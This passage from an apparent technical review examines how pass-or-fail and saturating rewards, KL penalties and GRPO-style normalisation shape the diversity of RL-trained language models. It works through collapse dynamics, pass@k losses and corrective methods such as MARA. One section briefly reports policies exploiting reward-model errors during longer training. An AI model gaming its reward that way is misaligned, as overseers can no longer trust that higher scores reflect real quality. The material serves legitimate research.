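At β = 0.001, a policy that always gives response C scores higher on the objective than a close copy of the filtered model that gives E 0.3% of the time. Dymetman makes the general point that, for small enough β, any advantage in pass rate outweighs closeness to π_ref. Perfect optimisation avoids this problem because π* scores higher than both policies and approaches the filtered model as β falls. However, a real network may be unable to represent π*.

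### What breaks the tie

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that without the penalty (β = 0), every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal. The filtered model is then only one of many optimal policies, and the formula for π* no longer applies.

Lochab and colleagues also consider replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. This has the same effect as measuring the divergence from a uniform distribution instead of from π_ref, so responses with equal rewards become equally probable. In the example, A to D would each get about 25%, and the effective number of responses would be 4. The exact optimum gives each wrong answer e^(−1/β) times the probability of a correct one, where β is now the weight on entropy. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers and gives no wrong ones is therefore a limit as β approaches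 0, like the filtered model. Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate this when they call that policy the unique optimum for a small enough bonus.

The difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty matters for language because there are so many wrong answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. If only a handful are correct, an entropy bonus needs β below about 0.009 for the correct strings to have more total probability than the rest. A KL penalty avoids this problem because π_ref already gives nonsense very little probability. Lochab and colleagues themselves warn that an entropy bonus over all outputs can shift probability to incorrect ones. The reference policy preserves the imbalance among good answers, but it also supplies most of the knowledge of what a sensible answer looks like.

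### Smooth curves have a different limit

A smooth, strictly increasing curve never produces an exact tie between different scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result: as β falls to zero, the optimum concentrates on the responses with the highest reward among those that π_ref can produce. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all acceptable responses share the highest reward. Under the log-sigmoid or the sigmoid, only C has it. The share of probability that goes to C in the example shows how differently the rewards behave:

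| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 25% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| Log-sigmoid | 17% | 65.8% | over 99.9% |
| Sigmoid | 13% | 46.4% | over 99.9% |
| Pass-or-fail | 12% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The smooth curves only delay the concentration on C as β falls. A cap such as min(r, 2) prevents it by giving A to D exactly the same reward.

### How much preference survives above the reference score

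The two smooth curves do limit how strongly the optimum can favour one good response over another. Under the log-sigmoid, a response level with the reference earns log(1/2), and no response can earn more than 0. The largest possible gap in reward at or above the reference score is therefore log 2. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives the largest factor by which training can change the odds between two such responses:

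exp(log 2/β) = 2^(1/β).

With a single reference response, the sigmoid gives a reward of 0.5 at the reference score and less than 1 at any higher score. The reward gap between a higher-scoring response and the reference is therefore less than 0.5, so the factor stays below e^(0.5/β).

| β | Limit for the log-sigmoid | Limit for the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | about 150 |
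| 0.05 | about 1 million | about 22,000 |
| 0.005 | about 10⁶⁰ | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

The factors approach these upper limits only when the responses' scores lie very far apart. C scores only one point above A, so the actual factors at β = 0.1 are 45 for the log-sigmoid and 10 for the sigmoid. With the raw score, the factor has no upper limit at any β.

At the values of β used in published experiments, the best possible policy can still have strong preferences even when the reward looks nearly flat on a graph. In the helpfulness experiments by Wang and colleagues, β ranged from about 0.14 down to about 0.02. The limit is about 140 at the largest β and about 560 trillion at the smallest. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 with their sigmoid, which gives a limit of e^100. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the same factor for a raw reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001.

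The same arithmetic shows how low the reference response should score. Suppose a developer wants training to change the odds between any two acceptable responses by no more than a factor of 2. Under the log-sigmoid, the lowest acceptable score must then exceed the reference score by at least −log(2^β − 1). This gap is 2.6 points at β = 0.1 and 5.7 points at β = 0.005, and each tenfold cut in β adds about 2.3 points. The required gaps are almost the same under the sigmoid. A barely acceptable response therefore scores too high to be the reference for this purpose.

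Moving the reference score in the example from 2 to −0.6 spreads probability more evenly among the acceptable responses, as intended. At β = 0.1, the log-sigmoid now gives A, B, C and D about 46%, 30%, 18% and 6%, and the effective number of responses rises from 2.4 to 3.3. E still gets less than 0.01%. The drawback is that the policy would favor acceptable responses less strongly over those just below the acceptable level. If the prompt had a sixth response with a score of 1.5, the original log-sigmoid would multiply A's odds against it by 17, but the log-sigmoid with the lower reference score would multiply them by only 1.6. A smooth curve can't be flat just above the threshold and steep just below it. A pass-or-fail reward changes abruptly at the threshold, so it would multiply A's odds against the sixth response by about 22,000.

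### When flattening reduces diversity

In the five-response example, the sigmoid produced slightly more variety than the pass-or-fail reward, even though it gives the acceptable responses less equal rewards. It rewards B and C slightly more than A, which partly offsets A's higher probability under π_ref. If the scores are higher for responses that are unlikely under π_ref, removing differences in score can make the policy less varied.

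Suppose two acceptable answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under π_ref, and the rarer one scores 0.2 points higher. At β = 0.091, optimizing the raw score multiplies the rarer answer's odds by exp(0.2/0.091), or about 9. This cancels its initial disadvantage, so the optimal policy splits 50/50. A pass-or-fail reward gives both answers the same score, so the split stays at 90/10. The effective number of answers is then 1.4, compared with 2 under the raw score.

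GX-Chen and colleagues give the general condition for such a balance: the difference in reward must equal β times the difference in log-probability under π_ref. They tested it in a simulation with two good answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rare one with a reward of 1.0. Their log-probabilities under π_ref were about −4.05 and −5.95. Under this condition, the probabilities should be equal at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The common answer was more probable at β = 0.15, and the rare one was more probable at β = 0.10. Equal rewards would have left the common answer about 6.7 times as probable as the rare one at both values of β.

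The raw score can give a more even split than a flattened reward even when it doesn't balance the answers exactly. Suppose the common answer is k times as probable as the rare one under π_ref, and the rare one scores d points higher. The log-odds of the rare answer are −log k under a pass-or-fail reward and d/β − log k under the raw score. The raw score therefore gives the more even split whenever d is between 0 and 2β log k. If d is negative, the raw score makes the imbalance worse. If d is greater than 2β log k, the resulting policy favours the rare answer more strongly than π_ref favoured the common one.

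For the 90/10 pair, the upper end of the range is 0.40 points at β = 0.091 but only 0.02 points at β = 0.005. A typical reward model would rarely score two answers within 0.02 points of each other, so at the smallest KL weights flattening should nearly always make such a pair more even. At β = 0.1, if π_ref makes one answer a thousand times as probable as another, the range extends to 1.4 points, which covers the score gaps between many pairs of good answers.

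Flattening should therefore help most when β is small, when π_ref is fairly even over the acceptable answers, or when the reward model gives higher scores to answers that are already more likely under π_ref. If the scores in the 90/10 example are reversed, so that the common answer leads by 0.2, the raw score at β = 0.091 produces a split of about 99/1, while the pass-or-fail reward keeps it at 90/10. Flattening is likely to hurt when β is large, π_ref is narrow and the reward model scores unusual answers slightly higher. A model that lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, as the Olmo 3 "Think" models did, would be a narrow π_ref. If its reward model also scored original answers slightly higher, a pass-or-fail threshold would leave nothing in the objective favouring rarer answers unless the developer added an explicit correction such as MARA.

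## What training does when acceptable responses tie

Under a pass-or-fail reward and a weak KL penalty, the best policy is close to the filtered model. Training can produce a policy with much less variety than that, partly because of how policy gradients work and partly because some algorithms rescale the reward.

### How sampling breaks a tie

Without a KL penalty, all policies that give only acceptable responses earn the same reward, so nothing in the objective opposes a drift from an even mixture of those responses towards just one. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models recommends dropping the penalty.

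Suppose a prompt has two acceptable responses, A and B, and one unacceptable response, F. The policy gives A and B 25% each and F 50%. In the simplest model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a *logit*, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The training program randomly draws four responses and gets A, A, B and F. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75, so each acceptable response has an advantage of 0.25 and F has −0.75. The update adds up the advantages for each response. Before scaling by the learning rate, A's logit rises by 0.5, B's rises by 0.25 and F's falls by 0.75. A's logit rises twice as much as B's only because A was drawn twice.

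A sample with two Bs was just as likely, so the first step favors A only by chance. Later steps tend to favor A because it is now more likely to appear in the next group and get the larger push again.

Lochab and colleagues simulated this process with three correct tokens. GRPO ended with one dominant token even when all three started equally likely, and it got there faster when the starting probabilities were more uneven. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simple choice among fixed options, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, eventually put all the probability on one option if there is no KL penalty. The theorem applies to unlimited training, so it doesn't establish how concentrated the probabilities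 would become in a run of ordinary length.

### The likelier response pulls ahead

Sampling noise is not the only cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training with exact gradients, as if the program could sample every response infinitely often. For a policy with one logit per response, they show that

rate of change of log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B,

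where p is a response's current probability and a is its advantage. Under a pass-or-fail reward, A and B have the same advantage, which equals the policy's failure rate f. The right-hand side becomes f × (p_A − p_B), so whichever acceptable response is already more common gains on the other.

Sinha and colleagues' formula supports their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but only while some responses still fail. Once every response passes, f is zero and the drift stops.

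How uneven the policy becomes before then depends on how much failure there was to remove. For two acceptable responses and one unacceptable one, the equations have an exact solution. If d is the difference between A's and B's shares of the acceptable responses, then d³/(1 − d²)² grows in proportion to the odds of passing. The table applies this to a policy that starts with a 60/40 split between A and B:

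| Pass rate reached | A's share, starting from a 50% pass rate | A's share, starting from a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | – |
| 90% | 69% | 60% |
| 99% | 83% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 83% |

The filtered model would keep A at 60% in every row. Most of the lost variety comes from raising a pass rate that is already high.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives similar equations for GRPO with any number of correct and incorrect types of response. The correct type that is most common at the start eventually takes all the probability. Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the rise in the pass rate and the drift towards A by the same factor, so the table also holds for GRPO. Random errors by the judge also change only the speed, provided good responses still pass more often than bad ones. This assumes that all good responses are equally likely to pass, whereas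 a judge that misreads quality will pass safe responses more often than borderline ones. The paper also compares the effect of small groups to genetic drift in a small population. The random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so sampling four times as many responses halves them.

Real language models don't have a separate logit for each response, so reinforcing one river metaphor probably makes others more likely too. Sinha and colleagues tested a simple version of this in a grid where an agent could reach either of two end points with equal rewards. There were 35 routes to the first and seven to the second. Under GRPO, the agent came to choose the first almost every time, even though it had found both early in training and the objective included an entropy bonus. If the same happens in language, an idea that the policy can express in many ways would crowd out an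 equally good one that it can express in only a few.

### How much the KL penalty resists

A KL penalty pulls equally rewarded responses back towards their original odds, because it in effect subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each response's reward. If responses A and B earn the same reward and A's odds against B have doubled since the start of training, A's effective reward is lower than B's by β log 2. That is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001, while the gap between a pass and a fail is 1. At small β, this pull is weak compared with the updates from groups that contain both passes and failures, but it can still restore the original odds if training continues long enough after failures have become rare. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two equally rewarded answers kept their original 15-to-1 ratio.

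Language models trained with a KL penalty have also given narrow sets of answers. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model to train models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some data. The trained models found 16% of the valid answers in the causal puzzles, 32% in puzzles about three-dimensional shapes and 9.5% in puzzles about Boolean rules. With the same number of samples, a variant of GRPO that corrects for how common each answer is found 44%, 90% and 61%, so the models were capable of producing many of the missing answers. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the missing variety was lost through GRPO.

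### When the network cannot represent the filtered model

Dymetman gives another reason for collapse, which would apply even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it can easily learn to repeat one acceptable response by favouring a single token at each position. To match the filtered model, it must adjust its probabilities at every branching point so that all acceptable continuations keep their proper shares. Some networks can't do this with any setting of their weights, which makes them *misspecified* for that target distribution. When the model is misspecified and β is small, the objective favours a narrow policy that passes slightly more often over a broader one.

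Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences are valid. The reference policy chooses each token based on all earlier ones and produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The policy being trained is a *bigram* model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly, without sampling noise.

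| β | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an effective number of about 7.4. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated reference policies. At β = 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, but their average entropy was only 0.23, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model in the main example.

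Maximizing coverage also gives up a lot of validity in this example. The bigram policy that best covers the filtered model, by one standard measure, produces valid output only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy, so few developers would prefer it.

Misspecification also can't explain the whole collapse. A bigram policy that is always valid can still produce three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222, because each middle token can lead to one valid ending. Among policies that never fail, a suitable mixture of those three always has a lower KL penalty than any one of them alone. The limits of the bigram model therefore explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but the further fall to one must come from the path that training took.

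Dymetman's check supports this reading. A policy that could represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed at small β, because the steep early gain from validity drove it towards a single sequence before it could spread out. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests that lowering β in stages would help, although the evidence comes from a problem with 27 possible outputs.

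A large language model can use all the preceding text, so it doesn't share the bigram model's particular weakness. Dymetman cites proofs that no standard language model can represent some filtered models, but calls the link between misspecification and collapse a qualitative prediction. The size of the effect in a chat model is unknown.

### Groups in which every response passes

If every response in a GRPO or RLOO group passes, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. At a pass rate of 90%, about 43% of groups of eight contain only passes. At 99% the share is 92%, and at 99.9% it is over 99%.

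A pass-or-fail objective has no stopping rule, but these all-pass groups act somewhat like one. They also limit the drift described above, since one acceptable response can become more likely relative to another only through groups that contain a failure. If the objective has a KL penalty, only that penalty affects the update from an all-pass group, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference odds.

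GRPO partly offsets this slowdown. In a group of eight responses with one failure, subtracting the mean reward gives each passing response an advantage of 0.125 and the failing one −0.875. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 0.33, scales these to 0.38 and −2.65. As failures become rarer, each one receives a larger negative advantage.

### How normalisation brings small differences back

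The same division causes a different problem for smooth curves such as the sigmoid, because it can undo their flattening. The table shows the advantages in three groups of four responses:

| Rewards in the group | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990, 0.992, 0.995, 0.999 | −0.004, −0.002, 0.001, 0.005 | −1.2, −0.6, 0.3, 1.5 |
| 0.100, 0.992, 0.995, 0.999 | −0.67, 0.22, 0.22, 0.23 | −1.73, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 |
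| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first group, all four responses are very good and the sigmoid makes their rewards almost equal. The division enlarges the small gaps between them, so the best response gets a large positive push and the worst a large negative one. Under a sigmoid with one reference response, these rewards correspond to scores about 4.6, 4.8, 5.3 and 6.9 points above the reference. Normalising the raw scores directly would give −0.9, −0.6, −0.1 and 1.7, so the sigmoid has made little difference.

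In the second group, the one bad response accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, so the three good responses keep nearly equal advantages. Smooth flattening therefore works in mixed groups but is lost when every response is good, which is where it matters most for a satisficing reward. A cap or a pass-or-fail reward avoids the problem because its ties are exact. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this helps a smooth curve only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

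Several algorithms skip the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), RLOO and REINFORCE with a baseline only subtract a baseline, so their advantages differ by a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. With any of them, the first group in the table would produce almost no update.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides the most relevant experiment, because it used open-ended prompts and measured diversity. With a Bradley-Terry reward, no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards improved win rates on two chat benchmarks. It also increased the number of distinct n-grams and the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark. The paper explains that each score combines true quality with noise. When responses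 are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and the division magnifies it. When rewards were sparse and free of noise, removing the division had little effect. The paper's main method also rewards diversity, which may have contributed to the gain, so the result doesn't show how much removing the division would help with a flattened quality reward alone.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves that the minimum random error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) finds that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can greatly overstate advantages on low-variance prompts, and suggests removing it or filtering out those prompts. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models predicted the probabilities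 of chance events and earned a graded reward for accuracy. Standard GRPO made them overconfident, whereas GRPO without the division produced well-calibrated predictions.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a diversity bonus that should keep two answers in use. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted the predicted balance between them by up to 0.19, and the shift didn't rise or fall steadily with group size. A trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the prediction. Developers who use the shape of a reward curve to set a particular balance can't expect normalised GRPO to preserve it.

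### Why a flatter reward can train slowly

Keeping rewards flat can slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward variance* as the variance of the rewards that one policy's responses to a prompt receive. It proves that when the initial policy's average reward variance is low, the gradient is small and stays small for some time. The minimum time needed to raise average quality by a given amount grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. This holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

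In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true quality of responses. They trained five ordinary reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, and these correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores while preserving their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. After rescaling, its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five ordinary models.

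The perfectly accurate reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its strongest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. For about the first two passes, training on an ordinary reward model raised true quality more than training on ArmoRM's original scores. With longer training, true quality stopped rising sooner under the less accurate rewards, and it sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors.

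The compressed reward was an increasing transform of the true score, as every saturating curve is, so the result applies directly to flattened rewards. But low variance does more harm on some prompts than on others. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of q(1 − q), where q is the pass rate. That is 0.25 when half the responses pass and about 0.01 when 1% or 99% do. Slow training is what a satisficing developer wants at 99%, but at 1% the policy badly needs to improve, and 92% of groups of eight contain no acceptable response to learn from. A cap or a log-sigmoid suits prompts with low pass rates better, because both keep the differences among poor responses. High variance isn't good in itself, since some of it may come from oversensitivity to differences between equally good answers.

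Multiplying all rewards by one fixed number would speed up training, but at a given β it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Dividing by each group's standard deviation also speeds up training on the slow prompts, but it scales up small reward differences among good responses just as it does among bad ones, so training again favors some good responses over others.

### Coverage losses in mathematics and code

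Pass-or-fail rewards are standard in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Researchers in these fields report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k shows how many problems the model can solve given enough attempts.

*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) compared a model before and after GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

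| Samples per problem | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8% | 78.7% |
| 32 | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| 64 | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| 128 | 91.4% | 88.4% |

GRPO made the model much better with a few attempts and slightly worse with many. The paper describes this as reproducing a pattern that Yue and colleagues reported in 2025. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the pattern arises because training makes success rates on individual problems more extreme, so the model solves some almost every time and others almost never. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 10% and its average pass@64 is 99.9%. If training raises one success rate to 100% and lowers the other to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to 50% and average pass@64 falls to 53%.

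Training on small samples may make a model worse at hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses will usually contain no correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes much of the shrinkage to problems near the limit of the model's ability, where training can lock in wrong answers because of which responses happened to be sampled.

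Researchers disagree about how general the loss is. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the untrained model must score higher at large k if, among other assumptions, training lowers the probability of every route to success on a hard problem. In its counterexample, each problem keeps a second route to a correct answer, and the trained model never falls behind. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) lists work claiming that longer training on varied tasks extends what a model can solve, and concludes that a crossover shows how training moves probability between problems, not a fixed ceiling on ability. The modified GRPO in *Deep Dense Exploration*, which takes extra samples from chosen points within a response, reached 92.9% at 128 samples, above the untrained model. Karouzos and colleagues also found that Olmo models kept most of their diversity when reinforcement learning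 started directly from the base model.

The evidence may not transfer to open-ended prompts, because pass@k counts problems solved, not distinct correct answers. A policy that gives the same correct answer to a problem every time gets a perfect pass@k for that problem. If 60% of responses to a prompt are acceptable, pass@8 is already 99.9% before training, and it would stay high even if the policy collapsed to one good response. HypoSpace is more relevant to open-ended prompts because it counts the valid answers found, but its puzzles still have exact checkers and complete lists of valid answers.

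Drift may be smaller on open-ended prompts, since many of them start with a high pass rate and have few failures to remove. Mistakes by a language model judge could cancel that advantage. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses at random, about a third of groups of eight good responses will contain at least one apparent failure. Training on each such group makes a good response less likely. These effects balance out on average but not in any one run, so the relative probabilities of acceptable responses drift randomly. If one of those responses becomes too rare to be sampled, only the KL penalty acts directly to raise its probability again.

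## Methods that spread probability over the acceptable responses

A flat reward doesn't favour rare acceptable responses over common ones. At the optimum, rare responses keep the low odds they had relative to common ones under π_ref, and during training the gap tends to widen. Several groups therefore keep a quality threshold but also favour variety among the responses above it. One method raises the reward for rare responses, while others change the training objective, the choice of training examples or how a program steers a batch of outputs.

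### A bonus for rare acceptable responses

GX-Chen and colleagues call their method *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). It changes only the rewards, in three steps:

1. Choose a threshold τ. Responses that score below τ keep their ordinary score as their reward.
2. Among the acceptable responses, find the one with the highest probability under π_ref. This response is the *anchor*, z.
3. Give every acceptable response y the reward u(y) = r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

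The anchor's reward is its own score, because the bracket is zero when y is z. Any other acceptable response gets the anchor's score plus a bonus that grows with the response's rarity under π_ref. The response's own score has no further effect once it reaches τ, so MARA flattens the reward as a hard cut-off does, then raises it for rarer responses.

The bonus is exactly large enough to cancel the imbalance in π_ref. At the optimum, each response has a weight of π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β). For an acceptable response, substituting MARA's reward gives

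π_ref(y) × exp(r(z)/β) × π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every acceptable response has the same weight and therefore the same probability.

Suppose two acceptable responses both score 1 and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under π_ref. The more likely one is the anchor and gets a reward of 1. The less likely one gets 1 + β log 9, which is 1.22 at β = 0.1 and 1.0022 at β = 0.001. At either value of β, the bonus multiplies the less likely response's odds by 9, so the optimal split is 50/50, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would leave it at 90/10.

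GX-Chen and colleagues also give an equivalent version that keeps the reward at r(z) and replaces π_ref(y) with π_ref(z) in the KL penalty. MARA thus reduces the penalty for rare acceptable responses. Among acceptable responses it works like an entropy bonus, but the full penalty still applies to responses below τ, which keeps most nonsense improbable.

A training program can't list every acceptable response, so it picks the anchor from the current batch. If only one response in the batch passes, that response is its own anchor and gets no bonus. The bonus also has to keep its intended size. Under GRPO with a separate KL penalty, dividing by a group standard deviation of 0.5 would double the bonus and shift the optimal split in the example from 50/50 to 10/90 in favour of the rarer response.

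### Choosing 1 or 2 at random

GX-Chen and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026. Their October 2025 preprint reports two tests on language models. In the simpler one, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several KL weights and random seeds.

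Most runs reached a reward close to 1. All but one of the plain runs collapsed to a single number, while many of the MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout training and found that MARA matched plain training on correctness and had higher entropy over the valid answers.

Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the original model, so a few must have settled on 2. Random drift during training can explain those few, but the optimum under equal rewards can't. MARA's target is also a better starting point for resisting drift, because an even split favors neither answer.

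### Varied answers to chat prompts

For the other test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters scored the responses. In this test they set τ at an upper percentile of each batch's scores, so it rose as the policy improved. They then sampled ten responses to each of a set of NoveltyBench prompts and scored them with a larger Skywork model that was not used in training. The errors are bootstrap standard errors.

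| Measure | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, usual KL penalty | MARA, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 | 15.42 | 15.33 |
| Held-out reward | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 1.60 ± 0.11 |
| N-gram diversity | 0.413 ± 0.015 | 0.497 ± 0.014 | 0.514 ± 0.014 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.568 ± 0.012 |
| Embedding distance | 0.220 ± 0.009 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 0.192 ± 0.008 | 0.186 ± 0.008 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |
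| Distinct answers | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

The forward penalty is KL(π_ref, π) instead of KL(π, π_ref). It grows when the policy neglects responses that π_ref often produces.

MARA modified an algorithm similar to RLOO, so RLOO is the natural comparison. Both MARA versions had a slightly lower training reward than RLOO but a higher held-out reward. That pattern fits reduced over-optimisation, although the two reward models are from the same family and may share some errors.

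With the usual penalty, MARA led RLOO by 0.17 in held-out reward and by 0.26 in distinct answers, which is small compared with the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the standard errors of those differences are about 0.14 and 0.34. With the forward penalty, both leads were about twice their standard errors. But the table has no RLOO run with a forward penalty, so we can't tell how much of those leads came from MARA. The proof of equal probability also doesn't cover the forward penalty. In the 90/10 example, the optimum under that penalty would be a split of about 38/62.

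Semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.220 before training to between 0.186 and 0.193 under all four methods, and MARA with the usual penalty had the lowest value. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". On these prompts, the n-gram results best support the claim about diversity, and the held-out reward supports the claim about quality, but the training reward does not.

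In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA raised the average number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% in the main comparisons. Measures of structural variety changed little. The gain in high-scoring molecules disappeared or became a loss under some other settings of the algorithm.

### Equal odds for every wording

MARA's proof is about strings of tokens, but users usually care about ideas. Suppose that half of π_ref's metaphors for time are about rivers and half are about looms, with 1,000 acceptable wordings for rivers and 10 for looms. If all 1,010 strings become equally probable, 99% of the metaphors will be about rivers. The filtered model would have kept the split at 50/50. MARA also makes the strangest acceptable wording of each idea as probable as the most natural one.

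Length adds to the problem. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole string under π_ref, so long responses tend to earn larger bonuses. There are also far more ways to write a long response than a short one.

The WildChat results partly fit this worry. N-grams became more varied but embedding distance did not increase, as one would expect if much of the new variety lay in the wording. The count of functionally distinct answers suggests otherwise, at least for the forward penalty, so MARA may also have added some new ideas. The 1-or-2 task avoids the problem almost entirely when the model writes little besides its answer.

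Mistakes by the reward model matter more under MARA than under an ordinary threshold. With a pass-or-fail reward, a garbled string that wrongly passes stays about as rare, relative to good responses, as it was under π_ref. MARA gives that string one of the largest bonuses because it is so rare. A reward model that wrongly accepted one in 10³⁰ of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word strings would still accept 10¹⁷ of them, and at the exact optimum under MARA each would be as probable as the best response.

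No training run gets near that optimum, because the policy rarely samples nonsense at the start. The higher held-out reward on chat prompts also suggests that MARA did not make the policy produce a lot of bad text. Longer training or a weaker reward model could increase the risk.

Sinha and colleagues correct for the rarity of an outcome instead of a string. Their method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides an outcome's reward by the current policy's probability of producing that outcome. Without a KL penalty, the target probabilities are proportional to reward, so equally rewarded outcomes become equally common. With a penalty, β controls how far π_ref pulls the policy away from that balance. They argue that the penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and can serve its original purpose of keeping the policy close to the pretrained model. But the method needs a program that can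 tell when two responses amount to the same outcome, which is easy in HypoSpace's puzzles, where they tested it, and much harder for short stories.

### Training towards the filtered model

MARA deliberately changes the balance among acceptable responses. If π_ref already balances them reasonably and the main problem is that training destroys this balance, the filtered model is a better target. KL(π, filtered model) is infinite in practice, so it can't be the objective, but Dymetman points out that KL(filtered model, π) can be used instead. It grows when the policy gives too little probability to responses that the filtered model produces, so it penalises a policy that concentrates on one good answer.

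Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences that runs between these two orders. A number α sets the position: values near 0 favour coverage of all the acceptable responses, and values near 1 favour a high pass rate. Let p(y) be a response's probability under the filtered model. The training reward is

u(y) = (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, with a cap at 10.

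A failed response has p(y) = 0, so it earns −1. An acceptable response earns more when the current policy produces it too rarely. For an acceptable response, p(y) is π_ref(y) divided by the reference policy's pass rate on the prompt, which the program estimates from responses already sampled for training.

Suppose the filtered model gives responses A and B with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The current policy has drifted to 72% and 18%, and it fails the other 10% of the time. The rewards before subtracting a baseline are:

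| α | Response A | Response B | Failed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 1.22 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.49 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.0008 | −1 |

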